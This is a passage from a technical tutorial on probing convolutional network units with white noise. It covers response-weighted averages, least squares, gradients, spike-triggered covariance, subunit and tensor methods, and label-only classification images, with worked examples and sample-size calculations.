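For symmetric noise, the largest remaining distortion at pixel i is proportional to the excess kurtosis times (wᵢ/‖w‖)². If a filter has 25 weights of 2 and 25 weights of 1, with b = −10 to keep the threshold equally high relative to the spread of w·x, two-valued noise gives an estimated ratio of 1.98 between the two groups instead of 2. Skewed noise adds a term proportional to wᵢ/‖w‖, which shrinks more slowly as the filter spreads. Any non-Gaussian noise can still distort the estimate for a filter dominated by two or three large weights. Gaussian noise is no harder to generate, and the standard covariance analysis also requires it, so there is rarely a reason to use anything else.

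### The image area

A unit's theoretical receptive field follows from the architecture. Its width starts at 1, and each layer with a kernel k pixels wide adds (k − 1) times the product of the strides (step sizes) of all earlier layers. The digit network of Borji and Lin has a 5 by 5 convolution, a 2 by 2 pooling layer with stride 2, and another 5 by 5 convolution. The width grows from 1 to 5, then to 6, and then by 4 × 2 to 14, which matches the 14 by 14 maps in their paper. Attention, global pooling and some normalisation layers connect a unit to the whole image.

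Noise outside the receptive field does not make the map inside it less accurate, so cropping a full-size map afterwards gives the same result as restricting the noise from the start. Restricting the noise saves computing time and memory, and for least squares it reduces the number of unknowns. The experimenter should draw the noise at its final size, because resizing interpolates between neighbouring pixels and makes them correlated. Padding at the border or wrong alignment with the strides can make the unit respond differently to a small image than to the same patch inside a full one, so this is worth checking.

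Units near the border of the image have receptive fields that extend into the padding, so it is better to record from the centre. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, recorded from the central unit of each channel in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the image. They also resized the images to fit each unit's receptive field.

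A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so one large noise image can replace many small ones. The experimenter averages over the patches and responses from all positions. The patches overlap, but for a linear pre-activation this adds very little error. A 3 by 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time has 2,809 positions in a 55 by 55 noise image, about as many as are needed to estimate the filter with an error of 10 per cent.

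### The recording point

If the network's internal values are accessible, the pre-activation is usually the better recording point for a first-layer unit because its map needs no rescaling. For deeper units, the pre-activation and post-activation maps can differ in direction, so the choice depends on whether the study concerns everything that drives the unit or only what it passes on to later layers.

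Many networks place batch normalisation between a convolution and its ReLU. In evaluation mode this layer subtracts a stored mean m, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a learned constant β. All four numbers are fixed, so the convolution and the normalisation together form one linear filter with a bias:

z = (γ/s) w·x + β + γ(b − m)/s

The map of the pre-activation is therefore γ/s times the map of the convolution's output. A negative γ swaps bright and dark, so the map can look wrong to someone comparing it with the stored convolution weights.

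In training mode, the layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch instead. The response to one noise image then depends on the other images in the batch, and the normalisation cancels the effects of the bias and of σ on the layer's output. In common software, running noise through a network in training mode also updates the stored values, so the network stays altered after the experiment. The CIFAR-10 network of Borji and Lin has both batch normalisation and dropout, so anyone repeating their experiment has to switch to evaluation mode first.

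The same network applies its ReLUs "in place", so each ReLU overwrites the pre-activations in memory to save space. Code that keeps a reference to the pre-activations instead of a copy will end up averaging the activations instead. A simple check is whether the recorded data contain negative values. If thousands of responses include none, they are probably post-ReLU activations.

If noise never switches a unit on, the experimenter can map its pre-activation instead, and run a few thousand real images to find out why it is silent. If the unit stays off for those too, it is probably dead and contributes nothing to the network's output. If real images do switch it on, the noise is too weak or has the wrong structure for this unit. Raising σ may help a first-layer unit, but it is less reliable for deeper units because their inhibitory inputs grow as well. Any activation map should be reported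 with the share of noise images that switch the unit on.

### The estimator

Subtracting the mean response from every response first is an easy way to improve the plain weighted average. This does not change the limit, because the noise has mean zero. In a finite sample, however, the noise images do not average exactly to zero, and without the subtraction, any constant part of the response adds a multiple of their average to the map. If a linear unit's bias is twice the standard deviation of w·x, the uncorrected average needs five times as many images for the same accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues make an equivalent correction by subtracting the mean of all stimuli from the mean of those that preceded a spike.

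Another option is to present each noise image x together with its negative −x, and to weight x by half the difference between the two responses. Any part of the response that is the same for x and −x then cancels exactly. However, each pair requires two evaluations, and for a linear pre-activation the second adds no information, so pairing doubles the number of images such a unit needs. Pairing is worthwhile only when the part of the response that is the same for both images varies more than the part that changes sign.

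One such case is the earlier unit with partly cancelling filters, ReLU(w·x − 5) + ReLU(−w·x) with w = (3, −4) and σ = 1. For this unit, pairing reduces the number of images needed by about a quarter compared with averaging after subtracting the mean response. For a unit with exactly symmetric responses, pairing gives a completely blank map instead of one that shows sampling error.

Least squares needs far fewer images when the pre-activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, as in the first layer. With d input values, the fit has d + 1 unknowns, and each image gives one equation. The solution is therefore exact with d + 1 images, provided that none of them is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. Gaussian noise images satisfy this condition with probability 1. A 3 by 3 colour filter has 27 weights and a bias, so 28 images recover all of them up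 to rounding error.

The weighted average needs far more images than least squares because it treats the pixels as exactly uncorrelated. In any finite sample, pixels have small accidental correlations, so part of the effect of one pixel appears in the map at another pixel. Least squares measures these correlations and corrects for them.

Least squares also recovers a first-layer unit's weights after a ReLU if the experimenter discards the images that give zero activation. On the remaining images, the activation equals w·x + b, so the experimenter can solve for the weights from d + 1 of them. This doesn't work in general for deeper units, because different images switch on different units in the earlier layers. A fit to all the images still approaches the average gradient if the noise is Gaussian. With other noise, it can have the same bias as the weighted average. In the ±1 example above,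 the pixels are uncorrelated, so least squares also gives (0.25, 0.25).

Least squares needs much more memory as images get larger, because it requires a table of correlations between all pairs of input values. For 32 by 32 colour images, this table has about 9 million entries and fits easily in memory. For 224 by 224 colour images, it has 23 billion entries and needs 90 gigabytes in single precision.

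If the weights are available, averaging gradients is usually the most efficient estimator. For a first-layer pre-activation, a single image is enough. For a first-layer ReLU unit, the average has the right direction as soon as one image switches the unit on, and further images only refine the scale. This holds for any noise, Gaussian or not. For a deeper unit with gradient g, the relative error after N images is

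√((E‖g‖²/‖E[g]‖² − 1)/N)

The number of pixels does not appear. What matters is how much the gradient changes from one noise image to the next.

Wang and Ponce averaged each unit's gradients over only 200 white-noise images, with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They normalised and smoothed the result and used it as a mask to mark the unit's receptive field. That may well be enough images for a mask, which has to show only where the unit is sensitive. If the mean squared length of the gradients were 20 times the squared length of their average, the error in the average would be 31 per cent, which is too much for reading fine detail. A mask made from signed gradients can also miss regions where the unit responds equally to light and dark, because the gradients there can cancel. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients avoids this.

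Gradients have two drawbacks. First, each backward pass gives the gradient for only one unit, while one forward pass gives the responses of all units, so the weighted average becomes as efficient as gradients when there are many thousands of units to map. Second, a response with jumps, such as a class label or a heavily rounded output, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but its weighted average can still be informative.

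### The number of images

For a linear pre-activation with zero bias, the error of the weighted average follows from a short calculation. With z = w·x, one image contributes z xᵢ/σ² to the map at pixel i, and the mean of this contribution is wᵢ. For normal variables with mean zero,

E[z²xᵢ²] = E[z²]E[xᵢ²] + 2E[z xᵢ]² = σ⁴(‖w‖² + 2wᵢ²)

Dividing by σ⁴ and subtracting the squared mean, wᵢ², leaves a variance of ‖w‖² + wᵢ². The sum over all d pixels is (d + 1)‖w‖², and averaging N independent images divides it by N. Relative to the length of w, the root-mean-square error of the whole map is therefore

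√((d + 1)/N)

The noise level cancels, so stronger noise does not give a more accurate map of a linear unit. An error of 10 per cent requires 100(d + 1) images:

| Input | d | Images for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 colour patch | 27 | 2,800 |
| 14×14 grey patch | 196 | 19,700 |
| 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 307,000 |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 15 million |

With the million images that Borji and Lin used, the error for such a unit would be 5.5 per cent for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and 39 per cent for those of 224 by 224. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the slowest network they timed would need about 28 hours to process 15 million full-size images on the same hardware.

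These figures are for the error summed over the whole map, and a small receptive field becomes visible with far fewer images. The error at each pixel is about ‖w‖/√N. For a 5 by 5 filter in a 28 by 28 image, 1,000 noise images give a total error of 89 per cent, most of it outside the patch. A typical weight inside the patch is ‖w‖/5, six times the error at one pixel, so the patch already stands out.

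After a ReLU, the error depends on the bias. The response is independent of every image direction perpendicular to w, and each of these directions contributes an error proportional to E[r²]. For a zero-bias unit, E[r²] is half of σ²‖w‖² and the average slope is one half, so the squared relative error is approximately

d × ½ / (N × ¼) = 2d/N

Subtracting the mean response replaces E[r²] with the variance of r, which is (½ − 1/(2π))σ²‖w‖², or 0.34σ²‖w‖². The squared error falls to 1.36d/N. The same calculation for other biases gives these multiples of d/N:

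| b/(σ‖w‖) | Share of images on | Plain average | Mean response subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 112 | 112 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| −1 | 16% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.7 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 98% | 5.2 | 1.01 |

A unit that is rarely on needs many more images, whichever version one uses. Subtracting the mean matters most for a unit that is nearly always on. Paninski derives a result of the same form for spiking neurons. The angle between the average and the true filter grows with √(d − 1) and falls with the square root of the number of spikes. It is also inversely proportional to how far the stimuli that cause spikes shift along the filter, so a neuron with nearly symmetric responses needs a very long recording.

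The choice of estimator can matter more than the bias. For a first-layer unit with zero bias and a 32 by 32 colour input, a 10 per cent error requires roughly the following numbers of images:

| Estimator | Pre-activation | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 307,000 | 615,000 |
| Mean response subtracted | 307,000 | 419,000 |
| Pairs x and −x | 615,000 | 615,000 |
| Least squares on all images | 3,073 (exact) | 115,000 |
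| Average gradient | 1 (exact) | 100 |

The unit in this table has one weight for each value in the image, as in a fully connected first layer. A convolutional unit needs far fewer images because its weights cover only a small patch.

For deeper units, the multiple of d/N after subtracting the mean is roughly 1/R², where R² is the share of the response's variance that the best linear fit explains. A zero-bias ReLU fits this rule, with an R² of 0.73 and a multiple of 1.36. If a linear fit explains only 1 per cent of a deep unit's variance, the weighted average needs about 100 times as many images as for a linear unit, or 31 million colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The practical options are then gradients or a smaller receptive field. Li and colleagues used 500,000 images of 36 by 64 pixels, for which the formula gives an error of 7 per cent for a linear unit and 21 per cent for one with an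 R² of 0.1.

The experimenter does not know R² in advance, but can estimate the error by computing a separate map from each half of the noise. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, the relative error of their average is about √((1/c − 1)/2). A 10 per cent error corresponds to c = 0.98. This estimate includes only sampling error, because a bias from non-Gaussian noise would be the same in both halves.

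The following pseudocode combines these choices for one unit, with B images per batch:

```
put the network in evaluation mode and fix the random seed
d = number of input values in the unit's receptive field
n = N / 2
for half in 1, 2:
    R = 0;  X = zeros(d);  RX = zeros(d)
    repeat n / B times:
        x = B noise images of d values, Normal(mean 0, SD σ)
        r = pre-activation of the unit for each image
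        R  = R  + sum of r
        X  = X  + sum of x
        RX = RX + sum of r * x
    map[half] = (RX/n - (R/n) * (X/n)) / σ²
map = (map[1] + map[2]) / 2
c = cosine of the angle between map[1] and map[2]
if c > 0: error = sqrt((1/c - 1) / 2)
if c <= 0 or error is too large: raise N or average gradients
save map, error, σ, N and the share of images with r > 0
```

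## Finding features that the average misses

A unit that computes |w·x| has a blank response-weighted average, because each noise image and its negative cancel. Products of two pixels do not cancel, because two pixels that are both bright in an image are both dark in its negative, and their product is positive in both. An experimenter can therefore average the product of every pair of pixels, weighted by the response, and look for patterns in the resulting table.

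### The response-weighted covariance

For an image x with d pixel values, the matrix xxᵀ has the product xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. Its average over white noise is σ²I, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting this baseline and weighting by the response r gives the *response-weighted covariance*:

C = E[r(x)(xxᵀ − σ²I)]

With N noise images, the simplest estimate averages the matrices xxᵀ, each weighted by the response minus the mean response.

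Take a unit that computes |x₁| from a two-pixel image, with σ = 1. The average is zero at both pixels. The first entry of C is E[|x₁|³] − E[|x₁|] = 1.596 − 0.798 = 0.798. The second pixel is independent of the response, so all the entries that involve it are zero:

C = diag(0.798, 0)

The matrix shows that the unit depends on the first pixel and ignores the second.

In practice the pattern is rarely a single pixel, so the experimenter computes the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it scales without rotating. For an eigenvector e of length 1, the eigenvalue equals E[r((e·x)² − σ²)]. If the eigenvalue is positive, the direction is called excitatory, and images with strong contrast along e, in either polarity, tend to produce larger responses than images with weak contrast. A negative eigenvalue marks a suppressive direction, along which strong contrast likewise of either polarity lowers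 the response. If the eigenvalue is zero, contrast along e has no such effect on average.

Applying Stein's lemma twice, once for each pixel in the product, gives

C = σ⁴E[∇²r(x)]

where ∇²r is the matrix of second derivatives of the response. The average measures the mean slope of the response, and the covariance measures its mean curvature. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so all its curvature sits at the kinks where ReLUs switch on. Software that computes second derivatives image by image will miss the kinks and return zeros. If gradients are available, σ²E[∇r(x)xᵀ] has the correct limit.

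For a second-layer pre-activation, with first-layer filters wₖ, biases bₖ and outgoing weights vₖ, the kinks give an exact formula:

C = σ⁴(v₁q₁w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂q₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …)

Here qₖ is the probability density of the first-layer pre-activation at zero, where its ReLU switches on. Excitatory filters enter with a plus sign and inhibitory ones with a minus sign. Take the earlier unit ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x), with w₁ = (3, −4), w₂ = (4, 3) and σ = 1. Its average is (−0.5, −3.5), which resembles neither filter. The covariance has eigenvalues 1.995 along w₁ and −1.995 along w₂, so it separates the two filters.

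Neuroscientists usually divide by the total number of spikes and subtract the spike-triggered average from each stimulus before forming the products. The subtraction changes how the signs should be interpreted. For a single ReLU with zero bias and σ = 1, the response-weighted mean of (e·x)² along the filter is 2, above the baseline of 1, but the variance around the weighted mean is only 0.43. The filter therefore looks excitatory without the subtraction and suppressive with it. Samengo and Gollisch show the same reversal in a simulated neuron with two filters, and prove that both versions find the same relevant directions unless an eigenvalue equals the baseline.

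### Counting the features

A single ReLU unit also produces an eigenvector along its own filter, because its response bends at the threshold. For w = (3, −4) with zero bias and σ = 1, the eigenvalue is 1.995. Treating the average and this eigenvector as two features would count the same filter twice, so the average has to be projected out first. Schwartz and colleagues do this by removing each stimulus's component along the average before they compute the covariance.

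However, removing the component along the average from the images can hide a real feature. In the unit ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x), the direction perpendicular to the average is an equal mixture of the two filters. Excitation and inhibition cancel along it, so the reduced matrix is zero and the count stops at one. It is safer to compute the eigenvectors from the full images and then subtract from each eigenvector its component along the average. Here, both eigenvectors leave a remainder in the same new direction, which correctly raises the count to two. For the single ReLU unit, the subtraction leaves no remainder, so the count stays at one.

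With Gaussian noise and unlimited data, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall note, a neuron that depends on K filters changes the covariance in exactly K directions, and all other eigenvalues are zero. In a finite sample the other eigenvalues scatter around zero. If the number of images is much larger than d, they lie roughly between

−2σ²s√(d/N) and +2σ²s√(d/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the response. This scatter shrinks as N grows, while a real eigenvalue settles at a fixed level, so a plot of the eigenvalues against N is a useful first check.

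A shuffle test sets the boundary more carefully. Schwartz and colleagues shift the spike train by a random amount relative to the stimulus, recompute the eigenvalues, and repeat this 1,000 times to obtain 95 per cent intervals for the largest and the smallest. A shift preserves the timing of the spikes. A feed-forward network has no timing to preserve, so the experimenter can put the responses in random order:

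```
X = N noise images, one per row;  r = responses - mean response
a = Xᵀ r / N
C = Xᵀ diag(r) X / N
repeat 1,000 times:
    s = r in random order
    store largest and smallest eigenvalue of Xᵀ diag(s) X / N
high = 97.5th percentile of the stored largest eigenvalues
low  = 2.5th percentile of the stored smallest eigenvalues
candidates = eigenvectors of C with eigenvalues above high or below low
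```

In this nested test, if any eigenvalue falls outside its interval, the experimenter accepts the most extreme one, removes its direction from all the images, and repeats the test in the remaining space. The interval depends on the number of dimensions, so a threshold from the full space is slightly too strict for the remaining space. This matters for small patches, where going from 27 dimensions to 24 narrows the interval by about 6 per cent. With thousands of pixels, a single round gives almost the same answer. The average needs its own shuffle test, on its length, because a blank map still contains sampling error and would otherwise count as a feature.

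Finding a direction in the matrix doesn't require a number of images proportional to d², even though the matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries. For a unit that computes |w·x|, the squared relative error of the eigenvector with N images is about 1.71d/N, so an error of 10 per cent takes about 34,000 images for a 14 by 14 grey patch and 526,000 for a 32 by 32 colour image. These numbers are 2.75 times as large if the mean response isn't subtracted. In the 14 by 14 case, if w has length 1 and σ = 1, the real eigenvalue is 0.80 and the shuffled ones lie within about ±0.09.

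The number of images needed rises with the number of features, because each feature adds variation that acts as noise when estimating the others. For a sum of ten such terms with perpendicular filters of equal strength, reaching a 10 per cent error takes about 685 images per input value, or 2.1 million images in total for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Schwartz and colleagues report a similar scale for neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex, where estimates typically needed at least 100 spikes per stimulus dimension.

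In their simulations, the two-filter model of a complex cell fired 4,298 spikes in response to 50,000 stimuli of 48 values each. The average had no structure, but two eigenvalues were well above the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the two filters. A second model neuron divided the output of one filter by a term that grew with the outputs of two others. Its average showed the first filter, and two low eigenvalues revealed the others. Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002), in *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*, used this kind of analysis on real complex cells in the cat. *Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021) applies it to the image classifier VGG16.

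Non-Gaussian noise can produce false eigenvectors that pass the shuffle test. When Schwartz and colleagues switched the second model neuron to two-valued stimuli, two extra suppressive eigenvectors appeared, each with a few strong pixels. They appeared because, if every pixel is +1 or −1, xᵢ² is always 1 and the diagonal of xxᵀ − I is always zero. For a unit with one filter w spread over many pixels, the matrix is then roughly a multiple of wwᵀ with its diagonal entries wᵢ² missing. The missing entries are largest at the pixels with the largest weights, and their absence produces false suppressive eigenvectors concentrated there.

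Noise that is radially symmetric but not Gaussian, such as images scaled to the same total contrast, can still be used. Samengo and Gollisch prove that the irrelevant directions then share a common eigenvalue, which may differ from the noise variance; in one of their simulations it was 0.8 instead of 1. The shuffle test uses the wrong baseline in this case, so they replace it with a rotation test, which randomly rotates each spike-triggered stimulus within the space under test while keeping its length. In a 20-dimensional example, this test found the two correct directions from only 50 spikes.

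All these counts rely on the unit depending on far fewer directions than there are input values, which may not be true in a convolutional network. If the earlier second-layer unit with 288 terms reads from 3 by 3 colour filters, its receptive field covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, or 75 values, so the filters will normally span the whole 75-dimensional space. Every eigenvalue can then differ from zero, and how many pass the test depends mainly on how many images are used. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall saw the same pattern in the integrate-and-fire neuron, where they found more significant eigenvectors as they added spikes. The leading eigenvectors still show the directions in which the response curves most, but counting the significant ones reveals little about the unit.

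### Why the eigenvectors need not be the filters

The eigenvectors of C usually don't match a unit's filters, because eigenvectors of C are always perpendicular to each other and filters usually are not. For example, suppose a unit computes |u·x| + |v·x| with u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 1. Its average is zero, and its covariance is 0.798(uuᵀ + vvᵀ). The eigenvectors are the two bisectors, u + v with eigenvalue 1.277 and u − v with eigenvalue 0.319. Both filters lie 27 degrees from u + v. The eigenvectors span the same plane as u and v, which is all the method guarantees. If u and v were perpendicular and of equal length, the two eigenvalues would be equal, and any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would be eigenvectors.

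This is especially misleading for a convolutional network, where a unit often combines shifted copies of one filter. Take a row of four pixels and the unit

|x₁ + x₂| + |x₂ + x₃| + |x₃ + x₄|

Each term covers two neighbouring pixels. With σ = 1, the nonzero eigenvalues and their eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector |
|---|---|
| 1.93 | (0.27, 0.65, 0.65, 0.27) |
| 1.13 | (0.50, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50) |
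| 0.33 | (0.65, −0.27, −0.27, 0.65) |

The unit contains only a small blob repeated at three positions, but the recovered features look like one broad blob, a bright–dark edge and a bar with flanks. Someone could mistake them for three detectors of increasing spatial frequency.

The subspace is still useful because it reduces the problem to a few dimensions. For a neuron, the experimenter next estimates the nonlinearity from grouped stimuli, as with a single filter. Schwartz and colleagues consider this practical for one or two filters, since the data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With a network, the experimenter can instead present images made only from the eigenvectors and map the response directly. For |u·x| + |v·x|, images on a circle in the plane of the two eigenvectors give a response with kinks at 90 and 143 degrees from u, and at the opposite points. A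 kink occurs where the image is perpendicular to a filter, so the kinks identify u and v.

Gradients, when available, reveal the subspace more directly. Every gradient of a second-layer pre-activation is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, so it lies exactly in the relevant subspace, whatever the noise. The matrix E[∇r∇rᵀ] averages the product of each gradient with its own transpose, so opposite gradients do not cancel, but it does not distinguish excitation from suppression. For |u·x| + |v·x|, the gradient is u + v or u − v, up to sign, and the gradients on either side of a kink differ by 2u or 2v. The methods that follow are mainly for systems that provide only responses.

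### Subunit methods

Neuroscientists call the filters behind such a unit its subunits. In the retina, they correspond to bipolar cells, which feed the ganglion cells that send spikes out of the eye. Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, look for subunits by approximating each stimulus that caused a spike as a weighted sum of a few patterns called modules. The weights can have either sign, but no module may contain negative pixels. The algorithm starts from random modules, then alternates between finding the best weights for the current modules and the best modules for those weights. It occasionally perturbs the modules to reduce the chance of getting stuck in a poor solution.

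Noise pixels are independent before selection, so the modules can only reflect correlations that the subunits introduce. Within one subunit, a bright pixel can cancel a dark one before the subunit's nonlinearity. This makes a spike less likely, so pixels of the same subunit are positively correlated in the selected stimuli. Pixels in different subunits cancel less easily because each subunit applies its nonlinearity before their signals are combined. The method therefore requires white noise and nonlinear subunits. If the subunits were linear, they would merge into a single filter.

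Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cell that was shown Gaussian noise images of 16 by 16 pixels. Four subunits of 4 by 4 pixels tiled the centre, and a fifth overlapped all of them. The method recovered all five from 3,500 spikes, and accuracy levelled off at about 1,500, or six spikes per pixel. Only some images cause a spike, so the method needs more images than spikes. If 5 per cent of images caused one, 3,500 spikes would take 70,000 images. The number of modules does not have to be exact. With 20 modules, the extra ones looked like noise, and thresholds on spatial smoothness and effect on firing separated them from the real ones.

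On recordings from salamander ganglion cells, covariance analysis gave patterns resembling a Fourier decomposition of the receptive field, much like the three eigenvectors in the table, while the factorisation gave compact spots. To test whether these spots were real components of the circuit, Liu and colleagues also recorded from 17 bipolar cells. Nine had a receptive field that closely matched a subunit of at least one ganglion cell. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map, because the bipolar recordings were independent of the factorisation. *Dissecting cascade computational components in spiking neural networks* (Jia, Xing and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated spiking networks with several layers.

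The requirement that modules be non-negative seriously restricts the method's use on vision networks. Liu and colleagues point out that the method cannot find opposite contrast preferences within one subunit, so it would miss the surround of a bipolar cell. First-layer filters in trained networks often detect edges, with positive weights on one side and negative on the other, and a non-negative module cannot represent such a filter. The method also needs a rule for which images count as causing a response, such as those with activations in the top 5 per cent.

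A convolutional model allows both positive and negative weights, and is constrained instead by using the same filters at every position. *Convolutional Spike-Triggered Covariance Analysis for Neural Subunit Models* (Wu, Park and Pillow, 2015) assumes that the first stage applies one or more filters at many positions, with the same nonlinearity everywhere, and that the second stage adds the results with pooling weights and applies an output nonlinearity. One channel of a convolutional layer fits the first stage exactly, because its filter and bias are the same at all positions. Different channels usually have different biases, so a unit that takes input from many channels fits less well.

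The known layout resolves much of the ambiguity of the eigenvectors. In the four-pixel example, only one copy of the filter covers the first pixel, so the first row of C, (0.564, 0.564, 0, 0), is that copy up to scale. Fitting the model to the whole matrix uses the same information from every entry and is less sensitive to noise. The model also has far fewer numbers to estimate than C. For one 5 by 5 filter at 25 positions, the receptive field is 9 by 9 pixels, so C has 3,321 distinct entries, while the model has 25 filter weights and 25 pooling weights. On data from the monkey's primary visual cortex, Wu and colleagues report almost the same prediction accuracy as a full maximum-likelihood fit, with substantially less computation.

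### Wiener and Hermite expansions

The covariance also supplies the second-order term of Wiener's series, which predicts the response as

r ≈ r̄ + a·x/σ² + (xᵀCx − σ² tr C)/(2σ⁴)

where r̄ is the mean response, a is the response-weighted average and tr C is the sum of the diagonal entries of C. For |x₁| with σ = 1, this gives 0.399 + 0.399x₁². The prediction is good for typical noise but poor outside its range: at x₁ = 5 it is 10.4 instead of 5. Covariance analysis takes only the subspace from C, so, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, it can also describe a neuron in which one signal divides another, which a sum of squares cannot.

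For a unit with a single filter, the series becomes an expansion in Hermite polynomials of t, the projection of the image onto the filter, scaled to variance 1. The first four are 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. Under Gaussian noise they are uncorrelated, so each order accounts for its own share of the response's variance:

| Order | ReLU with zero bias | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 73% | 0% |
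| 2 (covariance) | 23% | 88% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 7.3% |

The average and the covariance together capture nearly all the variance in both cases. With several filters, each order also includes products of different projections. Pillow and Simoncelli, in *Dimensionality reduction in neural models*, combine the first two orders in a single method that finds the filters carrying the most information about the response through changes in mean and variance. This removes the need to project out the average, but the method cannot find features that appear only at higher orders.

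### Third-order tensors

The third-order term can separate filters that the covariance mixes. It is a tensor, a three-dimensional table of products of three pixels, corrected to remove the lower orders. For a second-layer pre-activation, this tensor is a sum with one term per filter, wₖ⊗wₖ⊗wₖ, whose entries are products of three of the filter's weights. Although a matrix can be split into such products in many ways, the split of a third-order tensor is unique if the filters are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

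A small example shows how this works. Let the unit be ReLU(u·x − 1) + ReLU(v·x − 1), with u and v as before and σ = 1. Its covariance is 0.242(uuᵀ + vvᵀ), which again has the bisectors as eigenvectors. Multiplying the tensor by the direction (1, 0) along one of its sides reduces it to a matrix, T = 0.242(uuᵀ + 0.6vvᵀ), because u·(1, 0) = 1 and v·(1, 0) = 0.6. The filters now have different weights in the two matrices. The product of T and the inverse of C is

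| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0.6 |

Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are exactly u and v.

*Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) uses tensor decomposition to train networks with one hidden layer. It proves that the decomposition converges to the global optimum under certain non-degeneracy conditions, and that the number of samples needed is polynomial in the input dimension and the number of neurons. The same mathematics applies if a frozen network supplies the responses. The guarantee can therefore cover second-layer pre-activations, which are outputs of a network with one hidden layer, but not units in deeper layers.

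In ReLU networks, a filter's weight in the third-order tensor is proportional to its bias, so filters with zero bias disappear from the tensor and those with a small bias are hard to find. The 288 filters also fail the condition of linear independence, because they act on a patch of only 75 values. The method suits a unit with a few distinct filters and clear thresholds.

The full tensor for a 32 by 32 colour image would have 29 billion entries, but first using the covariance to reduce the image to ten directions cuts this to 1,000.

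### When the first two orders vanish

Some units leave no trace in either the average or the covariance. An example is

|x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2

The first two terms contribute 0.798 times the identity matrix to C, and the last two subtract the same amount, so C is zero. The average and the third-order tensor are also zero because the response is the same for x and −x. The unit still responds to its input, with a value of −0.41 for the image (1, 0) and +0.41 for (0.71, 0.71), but the lowest-order tensor that isn't zero is the fourth.

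Theorists who study how to learn a function of one hidden direction from Gaussian data call this lowest order the information exponent. Methods that correlate the response with polynomials of the input need a number of samples roughly proportional to d if the exponent is 1 or 2, and to d^(k/2) if the exponent k is larger. Order 4 therefore requires about d times as many images as order 2, ignoring constant factors. For a 32 by 32 colour image, d is about 3,000, which makes a direct fourth-order estimate infeasible for most experiments.

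Changing the response before the analysis can avoid this drawback. If the experimenter squares the responses of the four-term unit and computes the covariance again with σ = 1, both pixels get an eigenvalue of 0.117 and any other pixels get zero. The squared response is large when the unit's response is far from zero in either direction, which happens more often in images with strong contrast in the two pixels. The calculation needs no new network evaluations, and it is worth trying whenever a unit's response varies over the noise but both the average and the covariance fail the shuffle test. Because the eigenvalues then describe the squared response, their signs do not show whether a direction excites or suppresses the unit.

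## Probing a classifier through its labels alone

Computing the averages and covariances above requires a number from the network for every image, but some classifiers return only a label, such as "cat" or "7". A label carries less information than a score, but it is enough to compute a classification image, which comes in two forms.

### Noise on a signal and noise alone

In the first form, each image contains one of two known signals plus noise. Borji and Lin used a convolutional network that tells the digit 1 from the digit 7. They mixed a digit s with white noise n as γs + (1 − γ)n and recorded the label for about 10 million mixtures. They then sorted the noise images into four groups, by the digit in the mixture and the label it received. If n̄₁₇ is the mean noise on trials with a 1 that the network labelled 7, the classification image is

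c = (n̄₁₁ + n̄₇₁) − (n̄₁₇ + n̄₇₇)

Where c is bright, a brighter pixel makes the label 1 more likely. The averages include only the noise, because the digits would otherwise show up in the map.

Errors are the most informative trials. Suppose a linear classifier gives the right label on 97.7 per cent of trials. The noise along its template then averages 2.4σ towards the wrong answer on errors, but only 0.06σ towards the right answer on correct trials. Averaging the four groups separately gives the rare errors as much weight as the many correct answers.

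The second form uses noise alone, sorted by label, which corresponds to γ = 0. In the example of 1 and 7, the map at γ = 0 was fainter than the map at γ = 0.3 but still resembled it. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) treated this form as a special case of the first and used it on people. They drew 150,000 random points in a space of image features, turned each into a picture, and asked online workers whether they saw a car. The average of the points that got a "yes" looked like a car on a dark road. They avoided noise in pixel space because it almost never resembles a natural image.

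With human observers, the choice between noise alone and noise over a base image is mostly about effort. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, noise alone typically takes thousands of trials per person, and putting a blurred base image under the noise cuts this to several hundred. A network can run thousands of trials quickly, so the better reason to use a base image with one is to study its decisions near that image.

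Another variant, "bubbles", multiplies a known image by a random mask that leaves only a few small windows visible. *Troubles with bubbles* (Murray and Gold, 2004) proves that, for noisy linear observers, this method recovers much less information than reverse correlation. With a linear template w and a signal s, unmasking pixel i changes the score by wᵢsᵢ. If the signal is zero at a pixel, the method therefore can't measure that pixel's weight, however large it is.

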